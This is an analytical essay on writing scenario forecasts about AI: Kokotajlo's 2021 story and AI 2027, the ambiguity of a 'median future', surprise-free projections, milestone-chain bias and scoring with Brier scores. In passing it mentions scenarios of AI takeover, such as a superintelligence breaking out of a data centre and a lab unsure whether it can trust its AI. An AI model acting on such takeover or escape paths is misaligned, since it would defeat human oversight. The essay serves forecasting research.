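The charge is stronger against the date. Lifland told AXRP that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the work began. Kokotajlo's median had moved later by publication, but the team kept the story's date, which they still considered one of the most likely. The authors therefore had roughly 2027 in mind from the start and wrote much of the supporting forecast after the date was set. So, as in 2021, the story isn't separate evidence for its date. The authors openly began the slowdown ending by assuming success, then asked how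 it could come about.

None of this settles whether research would speed up fivefold. An author who writes strictly forwards can still overestimate the speedup and have superintelligence arrive too early in the story. If the reviewer is right about the shortage of computing power, the story moves too fast however it was written.

### Exercises, a contest and Laine's history

Kokotajlo didn't expect other people to spend a year on a scenario. He told jasmi.news about group exercises in which everyone writes for three hours and then spends another hour reading the results. At one exercise, the organisers printed the stories and taped them to a wall in order of how fast AI progressed in them. Two participants could then look for the date when their stories diverged, and wait to see who was right.

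He also suggested starting from *AI 2027*, accepting it up to the first point of serious disagreement, and writing a new branch from there. This saves an author from forecasting computing power from scratch, but the new story will contain any mistakes in the part it keeps.

The team had offered thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios. About 15 people entered, and Kokotajlo thought most entries were of very low quality. He marked one down because life stays normal until a superintelligence breaks out of a data centre and takes over, and another because a speech by the Pope leads to global government. Besides plausibility, he looked for stories that were coherent and readable and didn't skip important periods or questions. He admitted that plausibility was a matter of judgement, so a contest judged this way will tend to favour futures the judges already find believable.

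Kokotajlo named *A History of the Future* by Rudolf Laine, which moves forward from the present period by period, as a good example. He praised it for covering politics, ordinary people's lives and alignment as well as the technology, and for explaining why AI gains new abilities. He especially wanted optimists to write something similar. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had just published an essay with predictions for 2025, 2026 and 2027, but Kokotajlo was disappointed that Altman said so little in it about how to make AI safe and who would control it.

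### Testing policies

By October 2025, Turner and Kokotajlo were recommending scenarios as a way to test policy proposals. A policy's supporter tries to write a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better. At each step, she asks what happens next and whether anyone in the story has failed to take an action that would clearly benefit them. For example, if a treaty works only because neither country looks for a way to cheat, she has to explain why they don't.

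One of their examples was a law that makes AI companies liable for harm. They placed it in the world of *AI 2027*, where OpenBrain isn't sure it can trust its most advanced AI and a Chinese rival is two months behind. The company has to decide within weeks whether to keep using the system, and the threat of later lawsuits makes little difference. The authors conceded that liability could work well if the main danger were criminals misusing AI. Their example therefore shows that the law doesn't solve one particular problem, which its supporters may never have claimed it would solve.

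The test changed their own plans too. In a new scenario, they wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before AI could replace the best programmers. They then realised that neither country could check whether the other was keeping its promise, because much of the necessary technology didn't exist. So they added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it, which is essentially Robinson's backcasting.

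AI Futures Project treats the test as a minimum standard, so a policy that passes may still be bad. A policy may also fail only because the writer missed a way for it to work. A commenter objected that leaders don't always follow their interests, and that an insult on television could change American policy more than any strategic calculation. Turner and Kokotajlo acknowledged that readers can't tell from a story which parts its author is sure about, since it would be awkward to write that a government nationalises AI "with 38% probability".

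### Scenarios from 2026

In mid-2025, Kokotajlo planned to add two more branches to *AI 2027*, including one in which the government follows the team's advice. The team instead put its advice in a separate scenario, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), which it released on 9 July 2026 after about a year's work. In the announcement, the team called it "a recommendation, *not* a prediction". In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, all AI research becomes public, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

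The scenario still contains predictions. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* explains that its authors don't expect governments to adopt the plan but are trying to predict what would happen if governments did. In the terms used earlier, they wrote forwards from a condition they chose because they liked it.

Some readers found this mixture hard to accept. One objection that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* was that the scenario "conflates realistic prediction with aspiration". Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compared it to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly put aside politics and greed. That is a fair reason to doubt that the plan will happen, and the authors share that doubt. To challenge their forecast, a critic has to argue that even if both countries signed the deal, it would fail or have worse effects than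 they describe.

A day after the release, Larsen (2026) called in *Plan A* for many competing scenarios, some predictive and some recommending a course of action. He argued that the plans were hard to compare because nobody had publicly worked through a rival plan in nearly as much depth.

Governments and think tanks also publish scenarios, but in sets that cover a range of possible futures. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which updates a set from 2025, describes five "plausible and stretching" futures to help officials find policies that would work in all of them. *The future of AI*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes five futures chosen for variety as well as plausibility, ranging from a new slump in AI to an intelligence explosion. Officials can use such a set without deciding which future is most likely, a decision Kokotajlo had to make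 for every year he wrote about.

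## In what sense is such a story a median?

Kokotajlo first published his 2021 story as "What 2026 looks like (Daniel's median future)". The words in brackets were a backup title, which he added because he hoped other people would write their own stories about 2026 and didn't want to hog a good title that would suit all of them. He later deleted the backup because nobody else had competed for the main title and the backup had caught on more than he liked, not for any statistical reason. The backup title survives in his linkpost of 7 August 2021, under the username kokotajlod.

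Kokotajlo doesn't seem to have cared much about the word "median". Rohin Shah's draft summary for the *Alignment Newsletter* began by saying that the story described Kokotajlo's "median expectations". Kokotajlo asked him to add a sentence about the method, and said this was more important than mentioning that the story was his median. Shah added the sentence and kept the word "median" in the summary.

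A median has half the probability on each side, so it exists only if the possible outcomes can be put in order. Dates and sums of money have an obvious order, but whole histories don't. If one future has worse propaganda and cheaper chips than Kokotajlo's story, and another has better chatbots and a civil war, there is no rule for which comes first.

Someone can put stories in order by choosing a single quantity to rank them by. The organisers who taped everyone's stories to a wall sorted them by the speed of AI progress. The story in the middle was the median in speed, but its account of politics could have been the most unusual of all. Christiano similarly placed his failure story at about the 10th to 20th percentile on three separate counts. A "median future" in this sense is a good idea, but it describes only one feature of a story, and many very different futures share that feature.

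Aiming for the middle on everything doesn't solve the problem either. If ten features of the future are unrelated, and each has a 50% chance of falling in its middle range, the chance that all ten do is 0.5^10, or about one in a thousand.

### Four kinds of history

At least four kinds of history could reasonably be called somebody's median future:

- In a *pointwise median*, every quantity has its own median value at every date.
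- The *most probable history* has the highest joint probability of all complete histories told in the same detail. It is a mode.
- In a *step-by-step history*, the author picks the most probable first year, then the most probable second year given the first, and so on.
- A *typical history* has the general features that most possible futures have, including about the usual number of surprises.

Kokotajlo wrote his history one year at a time, and he told Collier that he had tried to make his best guess at the plausible continuation of each year. But in 2021 he defended the result by saying that he knew of no other trajectory that was equally detailed and clearly more plausible. That defense compares complete histories, and it would be true of the most probable one. The word "median" in the post's title adds a third standard, and a story can meet one of the three while failing the others.

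The pointwise median is the closest to the ordinary meaning of the word, but it can describe an impossible future. For example, an AI company might have three equally likely futures. It takes in 10 billion dollars and spends 2 billion, takes in 20 and spends 18, or takes in 30 and spends 20. Its profit is therefore 8, 2 or 10 billion. The median revenue is 20 billion, the median spending is 18 billion, and the median profit is 8 billion. A story that used all three medians would contradict itself, because revenue of 20 billion and spending of 18 billion leave a profit of 2 billion, not 8.

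The same thing happens with events. Say a stock market crash is certain to come in exactly one of the next five years, and each year is equally likely. Each year has an 80 percent chance of no crash, so the median for each year is no crash. Together, these medians describe five years without a crash, which cannot happen. An author who conditions on earlier years avoids this, because after writing four years without a crash she knows it must come in the fifth. So Kokotajlo's procedure has an advantage over drawing a separate median line for each trend.

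### Likely steps and likely histories

A story built by choosing the most likely event each year can still be quite different from the most probable story overall. Suppose there is a 0.6 chance that the leading AI companies stay level in the first year and a 0.4 chance that one pulls far ahead. If they stay level, three companies are equally likely to take the lead in the second year. If one pulls ahead, it has a 0.9 chance of keeping its lead. Choosing year by year gives a story in which the companies stay level and then one of the three takes the lead, which has a probability of 0.2. The story in which one company pulls ahead in the first year and keeps its lead has a probability of 0.36.

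An author who works forwards has the companies stay level in the first year, because that is more probable, and then has to choose one of the three possible leaders in the second. Her two-year history has a probability of 0.6 × 1/3, or 0.20. Her first choice ruled out the history in which one company pulls ahead and stays there. That history has a probability of 0.4 × 0.9, or 0.36, so it is almost twice as likely as hers.

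This problem arises when a less likely opening leads to a much more predictable sequel, which may well happen with AI. For example, if investors gave up on AI, the next few years might be fairly easy to describe, since nobody could pay for very large models. A boom could go in dozens of directions. An author who considers a boom slightly more likely will write one and then make several guesses about where it leads, so her full history may be less probable than one that began with the slump.

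A forecaster would have to compare complete histories to be sure of finding the most probable one. With ten candidates for each year, there are 100,000 possible five-year histories. The *AI 2027* team scrapped its first draft and started again, which helps a little because authors can reconsider an opening once they have seen where it leads. But two drafts are a very small sample of the possibilities.

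Which history is the most probable also depends on how finely the author divides up the possibilities. If the author above writes only that one of the three companies takes the lead, without naming it, her history has a probability of 0.6 and is easily more probable than the other one. Kokotajlo's requirement that a rival story be "similarly detailed" doesn't fully solve this, because there is no agreed unit of detail, so two people can apply his test honestly and disagree. The median of a date is much less sensitive to how the possibilities are divided. A forecaster whose median falls in 2028 can divide the year into months, and her median will still be somewhere in 2028.

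### Why the likeliest history has no surprises

Now suppose a story has twenty points at which something surprising could happen, such as a war, a bankruptcy or a breakthrough. Each surprise has an independent probability of 0.1. An author who works forwards leaves them all out, and this time she does find the most probable history. Its probability is 0.9^20, or about 0.12. Any history with one particular surprise and no others is nine times less likely, at about 0.0135.

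The chance of at least one surprise is 1 − 0.12, or about 88 percent. The most likely number of surprises is two, which is also the median. There are 190 ways to choose two surprises from the twenty, and each of those histories has a probability of only about 0.0015, but their combined probability is 29 percent. The single most probable history has no surprises, so it is unlike most of the futures that could happen.

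The figure of 88 percent depends on the surprises being independent. They tend to cluster, since a war makes a recession more likely and a recession makes bankruptcies more likely. If each surprise still has a probability of 0.1, clustering means that more futures have no surprises and the rest have more of them on average.

An author who wanted a typical history could list the twenty surprises, draw a random number for each, and include the ones that came up. On average she would include two. Readers would probably ask why she had chosen those two, and she could only answer that they were picked at random. That answer is fine if the story is meant to show what futures are generally like, but not if readers think she is predicting those particular events.

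### Kahn and Wiener's surprise-free projection

Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute had the same problem when they speculated about the next 33 years in an essay for *Toward the Year 2000*, a 1967 issue of the journal *Daedalus*. They identified thirteen long-running trends, including urbanisation, population growth and the accumulation of scientific knowledge, and projected population and national income figures that fitted them. They called the result "surprise-free", meaning that it seemed "less surprising than any other specific possibility".

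By that definition, a surprise-free projection is a mode. Kahn and Wiener described their main scenario, the "Standard World", as the "least improbable" future they could construct, but they didn't claim that it was much more likely than the others. They wrote that over long periods the curve of probabilities often seems very flat, so a forecaster has to choose almost arbitrarily between equally plausible courses of events. They admitted that any predictions had to be partly made up. Kokotajlo likewise wrote that he had to "make a bunch of stuff up" to reach the level of detail he wanted in his own story.

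A surprise-free projection can depart from a trend if the forecaster sees a reason for it in advance. Simple extrapolation gave Kahn and Wiener a world population of 7.2 billion in 2000, but they projected 6.4 billion because they allowed for other things they had reason to expect. Kokotajlo did the same when he had the growth of AI models pause in 2024. Both methods leave out departures that would take everyone by surprise.

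Kahn and Wiener excluded from their forecast any wars, revolutions, famines or depressions that would cause major changes in the established nations, as well as new mass movements and a Chinese economy growing by 10 percent a year. The years from 1900 to 1933 had brought the First World War, the fall of five dynasties, the rise of communism and the Great Depression. The next 33 years brought another world war, mass murder, the Cold War and the end of most colonial rule. Kahn and Wiener thought that probably nobody making a 33-year forecast at the start of either period would have predicted most of these events.

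They wrote that the surprise-free projection was the most natural one to make, but that it would be "very surprising" if any period of 33 years passed without many political and technological surprises. They suggested that a sceptical reader might find it useful chiefly as something to compare with other views and disagree with. They were right to expect surprises. Their list of economies for 2000 includes the Soviet Union, East Germany and Czechoslovakia, none of which existed by then, and for much of the 1980s and 1990s China grew at close to the rate they had excluded.

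They did add eight variations on the Standard World, some more peaceful and some more troubled. But even the most violent group had no large central wars, so none of the eight included the kind of event that had shaped the previous 66 years. Adding scenarios doesn't make up for the surprises missing from the first one if the new scenarios leave out the same surprises.

Kokotajlo's story covers only five years, which leaves less time for things to go wrong, but Kahn and Wiener's caveat also applies to its lack of discontinuities. An author who leaves discontinuities out can still say separately how likely she thinks at least one is. Using this method doesn't show that AI progress has been smooth, which has to be checked against the historical record.

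In his notes on a podcast about *AI 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz called the later scenario an attempt at "a baseline or median scenario" in which trends continue and nothing especially strange intervenes. But a baseline in this sense is a projection without surprises, which isn't the same as a median. The twenty possible surprises above show how much such a projection can differ from a typical future. Scott Alexander put it more carefully on the podcast, saying that from a certain perspective the scenario was the one in which nothing ever happens, because the trends don't change and no outside event disturbs them.

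Continuous change can be fast, as Kokotajlo said on the same podcast, so even a story in which AI might kill almost everyone can be one of continuous change. In *AI 2027*, AIs make OpenBrain's progress on algorithms 1.5 times as fast in early 2026. Later versions make it twice as fast, and by January 2027 it is three times as fast. None of these steps is a sharp break from the one before, but after several more of them, the human staff can barely follow the research.

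Leaving out surprises can make a story too slow as well as too fast, because breakthroughs would speed up AI while wars and recessions would delay it. The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, asked what would happen if AIs with human-level reasoning suddenly began to connect all the facts they had learned, which no person could hold in mind at once. Kokotajlo replied that the scenario contained no such explosion of discoveries, so it might underestimate the rate of progress. Without an estimate of how often each kind of surprise happens, a reader can't tell whether the omissions make the predicted date too early or too late.

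### Chains of milestones

Another bias does have a clear direction. It appears when an author divides the future into stages and gives each stage its median length.

For example, suppose AI must first automate programming, then automate the rest of AI research, and finally surpass people at everything. The lengths of the stages are independent and exponentially distributed, each with a mean of one year, so a stage is equally likely to end in the next month however long it has already lasted. The chance that a stage lasts longer than t years is e^(−t), which equals one half at the median, about 0.69 years. If an author gives every stage this median length, the last one ends after 2.08 years.

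But the median of the total is longer. The chance that all three stages together take more than t years is

e^(−t) × (1 + t + t²/2),

which equals one half when t is about 2.67. There is only about a 34 percent chance that AI will have passed all three milestones by the author's date of 2.08 years.

The separate medians add up to less than the median of the total because the stage lengths are skewed. A stage with an average length of one year can finish at most a year early, but it can overrun by two years, three or more. With three stages, there are three chances of a long delay, and one is enough to make the total late. The gap grows with more stages. For ten stages, the separate medians add up to 6.9 years, while the median of the total is 9.7. Using the most probable length of each stage instead of the median would be far worse, because an exponential distribution is highest at zero and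 every stage in the story would therefore end immediately.

This bias affects chains of milestones more than chains of calendar years. Someone who writes one calendar year at a time asks how many milestones AI will reach in that year. Under the same assumptions, the median answer is one. Her story therefore reaches the tenth milestone in the tenth year, which matches the median of the total time.

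But calendar years can cause the opposite error. If each stage takes two years on average, there is a 61 percent chance that no stage ends in a given year. An author who always writes the most likely outcome will therefore never report a milestone. In practice she would probably notice partial progress building up, but an event without visible partial progress could stay out of her story indefinitely.

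The bias towards early dates also depends on the stages being independent. If one cause, such as the supply of chips, speeds up or slows down every stage by the same factor, the stage medians do add up to the median of the total, and 2.08 years is the right answer. Real stages of AI research probably share some causes of delay but not all, so the true median would lie between 2.08 years and the figure for independent stages.

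Kokotajlo's 2021 story has a heading for each calendar year, so it mostly avoids this problem. *AI 2027* is more exposed to it. Its story also moves forward by date, but the team's separate forecast of takeoff helped them choose which milestones to focus on, such as a superhuman programmer and a superhuman AI researcher. Kokotajlo later wrote that he and Lifland couldn't clearly remember how much that forecast had also changed the time between milestones. In the scenario, it takes about a year to get from AI that can mostly do a research engineer's job to AI that beats people at everything, which the team calls "roughly our median guess". That guess is probably too short if they added up a median for each gap between milestones, but it doesn't have this bias if they estimated the whole period at once.

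### The median and mode of *AI 2027*

When the team planned *AI 2027*, they had artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that can do any mental work that people can, arrive in 2027 because that was Kokotajlo's median. More modelling and some new evidence moved his median to 2028 before publication, but 2027 was still his mode. The team kept the date partly to avoid the work of rewriting and partly because they didn't think setting the story a year later would change any of its implications.

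They put the change in the scenario's first footnote. Alexander also mentioned it in the subtitle of his launch announcement, *Introducing AI 2027* (2025), which reads "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

A median can move by a year without moving the mode. The percentages below are invented, but they show how this could happen:

| Year AGI arrives | First forecast | Revised forecast |
|---|---|---|
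| 2025 | 8% | 5% |
| 2026 | 18% | 12% |
| 2027 | 26% | 18% |
| 2028 | 16% | 16% |
| 2029 | 9% | 12% |
| 2030 | 6% | 9% |
| Later or never | 17% | 28% |

In the first forecast, the cumulative probability reaches 52 percent by the end of 2027, so that year is both the median and the mode. In the revised forecast, it reaches only 35 percent by the end of 2027 and 51 percent by the end of 2028, so the median moves to 2028, though 2027 is still the most likely single year.

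The revised forecast is right-skewed, with a longer tail on the late side. Most AI timelines have this shape, because AGI can't arrive in the past but could take many decades. The mode is 2027, and only 17 percent of the probability falls before it, with 5 percent in 2025 and 12 in 2026. Another 65 percent falls after it, with 16 percent in 2028, 12 in 2029, 9 in 2030 and 28 beyond 2030. Since more than half the probability falls after 2027, the median is later than the mode.

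The same argument works for a smooth curve. Call its height at date x f(x), and let m be the mode. If

f(m + d) ≥ f(m − d)

for every distance d, then the area under the curve after m is at least as large as the area before it. At least half the probability therefore lies after the mode, and the median can't come earlier. If the later side is strictly higher over some stretch, the median comes later. "Right-skewed" has looser definitions under which this can fail, but it holds for the common shapes of AI timeline.

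The authors' guess about the pace of takeoff is similarly skewed. They thought a year of the scenario's progress could plausibly happen up to about five times faster or slower. Going five times faster would save less than ten months, while going five times slower would add four years.

Kokotajlo had the earliest median on the team. Alexander wrote that the others, himself included, had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s, and suggested that readers think of the story as "an 80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that about 80 percent of futures would be slower. On the podcast he likewise gave only about a 20 percent chance that AI would move that fast. A percentile works for stories in this sense because it ranks futures only by speed, not by the rest of the plot. For Kokotajlo, whose median was 2028, the scenario was also fast, but closer to the middle.

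No single statistical term fits the whole scenario. Its date is one author's mode, and its pace after that is roughly the team's median guess. The events of 2025 and 2026 are largely extrapolated from trends. For the AI's goals, the team used the most likely of several hypotheses, which is also a mode. These choices are all defensible, but a reader can't tell from the story which kind of estimate a given page is based on.

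Kokotajlo later said he hadn't expected people to make such a big deal of the difference between his median and his mode. In November 2025, the team added a note to the scenario's introduction to prevent misunderstandings, saying that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians had been somewhat later. A difference of a year matters little to a government deciding whether to prepare, but more to anyone who wants to check the forecast. If 2027 ends without AGI, many people will say the scenario got the date wrong, although Kokotajlo already thought at publication that this outcome was more likely than not.

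## What does a story show that a probability estimate does not?

In June 2026, Kokotajlo told Collier that ordinary forecasting was great and that he encouraged everybody to do it. He called scenario writing "a complement to it rather than a substitute".

VipulNaik (2014) argued in *Claim*, a LessWrong post, that scenario planning was preferable to quantitative forecasting for understanding AI progress. A reader answered that forecasters should ask something more specific, such as when computers will become better AI developers than people. Convergence Analysis, in *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, recommended using scenarios alongside forecasts, arguing that neither AI experts nor forecasting methods predict AI reliably. This is a good reason to prepare for several futures, but not to trust any single story, since its author has to forecast too.

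AI Impacts listed five purposes for its vignettes. It hoped to

- check that abstract views about AI have plausible concrete versions, especially predictions of extinction and proposals for avoiding it;
- develop better intuitions by thinking scenarios through;
- notice themes that recur in different stories;
- reduce bias by filling out the range of plausible futures;
- keep a collection that other people could use.

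The last three require many stories, and recurring themes can mislead if the writers share assumptions. Christiano and Critch both imagined automated companies that people no longer understood, but they belonged to the same small research community, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two strangers would be. Kokotajlo's own reasons for writing apply even to a single story.

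### Testing an abstract view

Someone can have an opinion about the future for years without noticing that it is incoherent. Shlegeris, for example, had trouble writing a story with a slower takeoff. Estimating the probability of a slower takeoff wouldn't have exposed the problem, because he could have given a number without describing what happens in any year.

Kokotajlo told Collier that writing the story can surprise the writer in either direction. A writer who had dismissed a possibility as crazy may find that every step towards it makes sense. Or she may try to write down something she expects to happen and discover that "you can't fix the plot holes".

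A coherent story matters most to a reader who thought the outcome was impossible. If she had already given it a 5 percent chance, she presumably thought there was some way for it to happen, so seeing one written down should change her mind only a little.

It's harder to say what a failed story means, because the writer may be at fault. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50 percent chance to the claim that a long pause in AI development is feasible. Writers fail to produce a convincing story about such a claim 40 percent of the time when it is true and 80 percent of the time when it is false. After one failure, her probability should fall to

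(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 1/3.

That is a real change, but the claim is still quite plausible. Nobody has measured the two failure rates, so she would have to guess them.

The *AI 2027* team couldn't write a realistic ending with a long delay. It later wrote a long delay into *AI 2040*, but only by assuming a deal it didn't expect governments to make. The earlier failure was some evidence that a long delay was unlikely, but it didn't show that one was impossible.

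### What would chatbots say about themselves?

In the 2026 chapter of *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo considers what he calls "chatbot class consciousness". The name comes from Marx's idea of a class that becomes aware of its position in society. Kokotajlo told Collier and jasmi.news that he thought about the subject only because he was writing the story.

By this point in the story, entertainment chatbots and personal assistants have merged, and hundreds of millions of people talk to them regularly. Most users have at least a few open-ended conversations, so millions of times a day, somebody asks a chatbot about its feelings or desires. Some think they are talking to a person, some want to expose the chatbot as shallow, and others are curious. So Kokotajlo had to decide what the chatbots would answer.

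He reasoned from how companies train chatbots, which learn to give whatever answers the training rewards. Contradictory answers are embarrassing, so each chatbot settles on a consistent account of itself. When an answer offends people, they share screenshots, and the company adjusts the training. But users find a flat denial of feelings boring, and many don't believe it, so the chatbots end up talking about their pains and pleasures and about how unjust the system is. Excerpts go viral, and more users ask the same questions.

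Some companies in the story try to stop this, but users get around them with euphemisms, such as "anticipation of negative reward" for pain. The companies then compromise by making the chatbot say that the subject is speculative and link to scientific discussion before it continues. Kokotajlo left open whether the chatbots feel anything, and if anyone in his 2026 knows, they can't convince others.

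In late 2022, he thought the public's response to ChatGPT had put this part of the story on track, but in October 2023 he reversed the prediction in a comment under the post. He still believed that users wanted less restricted chatbots, but he had failed to consider how few companies would compete for them. The best models would be the biggest, and a handful of companies would control them. These companies could keep their chatbots away from questions about sentience, and most people would use them anyway because they were better. He thought he could probably have worked this out in 2021 with more care.

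Kokotajlo had already written most of what he needed. In the story's passage on propaganda, start-ups and small businesses rely on Google's models because large ones are expensive and difficult to build. He saw what this meant for propaganda but didn't apply it to chatbots' personalities a few paragraphs later. Writing year by year led him to a new question, but it didn't ensure that he used everything he had already written to answer that question.

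By June 2026, Kokotajlo again gave the prediction some credit, telling Collier it was "partly right, partly wrong". Companies had started with denials, as he expected, but hadn't kept to them. Anthropic had worked hard to give Claude a character, xAI presented Grok as a seeker of truth, and OpenAI treated ChatGPT more as a tool. Collier objected that Claude's and Grok's personalities seemed to come from their developers' convictions, not from customers' demands. Kokotajlo answered that if customers rewarded one of these choices, other companies would copy it, but admitted he had probably put too much weight on market forces. He also hadn't foreseen that people would post their strange conversations online, and that these would become training data for later models.

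The question was useful even though Kokotajlo kept changing his answer. One early reader wrote that the idea felt so obvious in retrospect that it was hard to believe it hadn't come up before. While writing an unpublished scenario at OpenAI, Kokotajlo similarly realised that if one company pulled ahead, its rivals would have a selfish reason to demand safety rules and transparency. The idea of lie detectors also came up during the *AI 2027* war games.

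In all three cases, someone worked out what people would want once they had a new technology. A forecaster estimating a probability has no particular reason to do this for people the question doesn't mention. But most of the evidence is an author's memory of how he got his ideas, and he can't know what he would have thought of without writing. Nobody has counted the people who spent weeks on a scenario and learned nothing new from it.

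### Finding where two people disagree

Kokotajlo told Collier that people who argue about "fast" or "multipolar" takeoffs often talk past each other, and that some of the confusion would disappear if each of them pointed to a story. The LessWrong moderator who chose his 2021 post for the site's curated list was used to timelines given as percentages and dates, and praised the post for being "concrete enough to argue with" even if most of its predictions turned out to be false.

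In a comment under the post, a reader pointed out that the largest models in the story's 2023 are only about four times as large as GPT-3, and mentioned a rumour that GPT-4 might have 32 trillion parameters. Kokotajlo confirmed that he expected growth to slow. He wrote that a dense model of that size by 2023 (dense models use all their parameters on every piece of text) would surprise him and make him expect powerful AI sooner, unless it performed worse than the trends predicted. If the two had compared only their median dates for human-level AI, they might never have discovered that they disagreed about model size, or what evidence would change Kokotajlo's mind.

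A story also makes it easier for other people to contribute. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, observes that people find it much easier to correct a flawed model than to produce their own. Kokotajlo's readers, most of whom hadn't written a forecast themselves, corrected his views on cultural change, news habits and model size.

But comparing stories can hide a disagreement or create a false one. Two people might write identical stories, although one thinks events have a 20 percent chance of going roughly that way and the other thinks the chance is 1 percent. Or they might agree that a boom and a slump are about equally likely, but one writes about the boom and the other about the slump. They need to exchange probabilities to discover whether they disagree, which is why the organisers of the 2024 workshop asked for conditional estimates.

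### Getting experts to commit themselves

Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that probably dozens of people could have written something as accurate as his 2021 story, but they were busy building AI at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, or trying to make it safe. Because they didn't write down what they expected, outsiders couldn't learn from them, and nobody could later tell which of them had understood what was happening. Sun agreed that this was a problem. Journalists and policymakers depend heavily on whoever is willing to take their calls or write a blog post, which skews what they believe.

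A story tells readers more than a probability does about why an expert expects what she does. If she says only that there is a 40 percent chance of human-level AI by 2030, readers don't know what she thinks companies, customers and governments will do in the meantime, and she could be wrong about that even if she is right about the date.

Outsiders can't check Kokotajlo's "dozens" because the people he means didn't publish their stories. He recalls that acquaintances at Anthropic and OpenAI told him in 2021 that his version seemed about right. That is some evidence for his claim, though agreeing with a finished story is much easier than writing one.

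Vague claims in a story also make it hard to hold its author to account. Kokotajlo had wanted experts to write scenarios partly so that others could criticise their mistakes. Looking back with Collier on his own scenario, he thought he had overestimated how quickly new chip factories would be built, but he said his predictions were "insufficiently quantitative to really judge how wrong or right they were".

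### What probabilities do better

The usual way to score a probability is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A forecaster who gives an event a 70 percent chance scores (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09, if it happens, and 0.7², or 0.49, if it doesn't. Her overall score is the average over all her questions. If the 70 percent event didn't happen, she scores 0.49 on it. If she also gave 90 percent to an event that happened and 20 percent to one that didn't, she scores 0.01 and 0.04 on those, and her average is 0.18. A forecaster who answers 50 percent to every question scores 0.25.

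The Brier score rewards honesty. If she believes an event has probability p but states q, she should expect a score of

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term doesn't depend on her answer, so she gets her best expected score by setting q equal to p. Overstating or understating her confidence makes that score worse.

A forecaster who gives probabilities for enough questions can check her calibration. She is well calibrated if about 70 percent of the events she gives a 70 percent chance happen, and likewise for her other probabilities. A single story can't be checked this way because its author doesn't attach probabilities to the events.

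Probabilities are also easier to combine than stories. Suppose three forecasters give an event probabilities of 20, 40 and 60 percent. If it happens, their Brier scores, where lower is better, average about 0.39, while their average forecast of 40 percent scores 0.36. If it doesn't, the figures are about 0.19 and 0.16. The average forecast never scores worse than the average of the individual scores. Stories can't be averaged in a comparable way. If one has a war in 2024, another a boom and the third a ban on large models, mixing them produces a fourth story that none of the three forecasters may find plausible.

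When a reader of the 2021 post asked Kokotajlo how he would apply a Brier score to it, he answered that the post was far too imprecise for that.

Treating every sentence in a story as a prediction made with 100 percent confidence would be unfair to its author. Suppose a story contains ten claims, its author thinks each is 60 percent likely, and six come true. If a critic scores them all as certainties, her Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.40. With her real probabilities, it would have been 0.24. The critic's method makes her look much worse than someone who says 50 percent every time and scores 0.25, even though she knew more.

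### Turning the story into questions

Someone could still rewrite the story as resolvable questions, meaning questions precise enough for an agreed source to settle. One sentence that looks suitable is Kokotajlo's claim that "hundreds of millions of people talk regularly to chatbots" in 2026. A possible version is:

*In December 2026, will at least 200 million people use an AI chatbot at least once a week, according to a named international survey?*

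"Regularly" has become "at least once a week", and "hundreds of millions" has become a minimum of 200 million. Kokotajlo told Collier that the real number was already in the billions and that he had slightly underestimated how far AI would spread. His forecast still counts as correct because the question sets only a minimum. If it also set a maximum of one billion, the forecast would be wrong. Both are reasonable readings of the sentence, and he would still have to supply a probability before anyone could score him.

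The passage on chatbots' feelings is much harder to convert. One attempt might be:

*On 1 December 2026, a panel will start 20 new conversations with each of the five most widely used chatbots by asking whether it has feelings. Will at least three of the five say that they do in most of those conversations?*

The panel would need a rule for answers such as "I may have something like feelings". Such answers are bound to come up, because Kokotajlo expected companies to make their chatbots hedge before talking about the subject.

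The question also leaves out Kokotajlo's explanation, which was that bored customers would force the change. Collier thought Anthropic had decided not to make Claude deny having feelings because the company didn't want to enforce an answer that might someday become false. If several companies did the same on principle, the question could resolve as yes even though Kokotajlo's explanation was wrong. A second question could cover the companies' motives, though they don't always explain them honestly. The converted question can therefore test his prediction but not his explanation, which is more useful for predicting what companies will do next.

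Precise questions can also be useless. *$1 Trillion into AI, and It Still Can't Ask the Right Questions*, by an employee of the forecasting company Good Judgment, describes asking four AI models to draft questions about Russia's war in Ukraine. ChatGPT favoured questions about action by the United Nations, where Russia can veto Security Council resolutions. Anyone could answer many such questions with near certainty and learn almost nothing about the war.

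### Clusters of questions

J. Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock suggested a way to choose better questions in *A Better Crystal Ball*, a 2020 article in the magazine *Foreign Affairs*. Tetlock is a psychologist known for his forecasting tournaments. They proposed using scenarios to decide what to ask, and forecasts to judge which scenario the world is moving towards. In outline, it works like this:

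1. Planners write several different scenarios for the distant future.
2. They look for early events that would be more likely on the way to one scenario than on the way to the others.
3. They turn these events into a varied cluster of short-term, resolvable questions.
4. Forecasters put probabilities on the questions and update them as news arrives.
5. Planners adjust their policies as the forecasts and answers start to favour one scenario.

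Suppose two scenarios from 2023 are equally likely, one in which AI models stop growing and one in which they keep growing quickly. The chance that a company will release a model ten times as large within a year is 10 percent in the first scenario and 50 percent in the second. The probability of continued growth then rises from 50 to 83 percent if a company releases such a model, and falls to 36 percent if none does.

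A second, independent question with the same probabilities would raise the probability from 83 percent to 96 percent if its answer were also yes. The second yes would add much less if the question were whether any company will spend a billion dollars on training a model, because a single company's decision could settle both questions. The questions in a cluster should therefore be varied. The 96 percent also assumes that one of the two scenarios must come true, but the future might look like neither.

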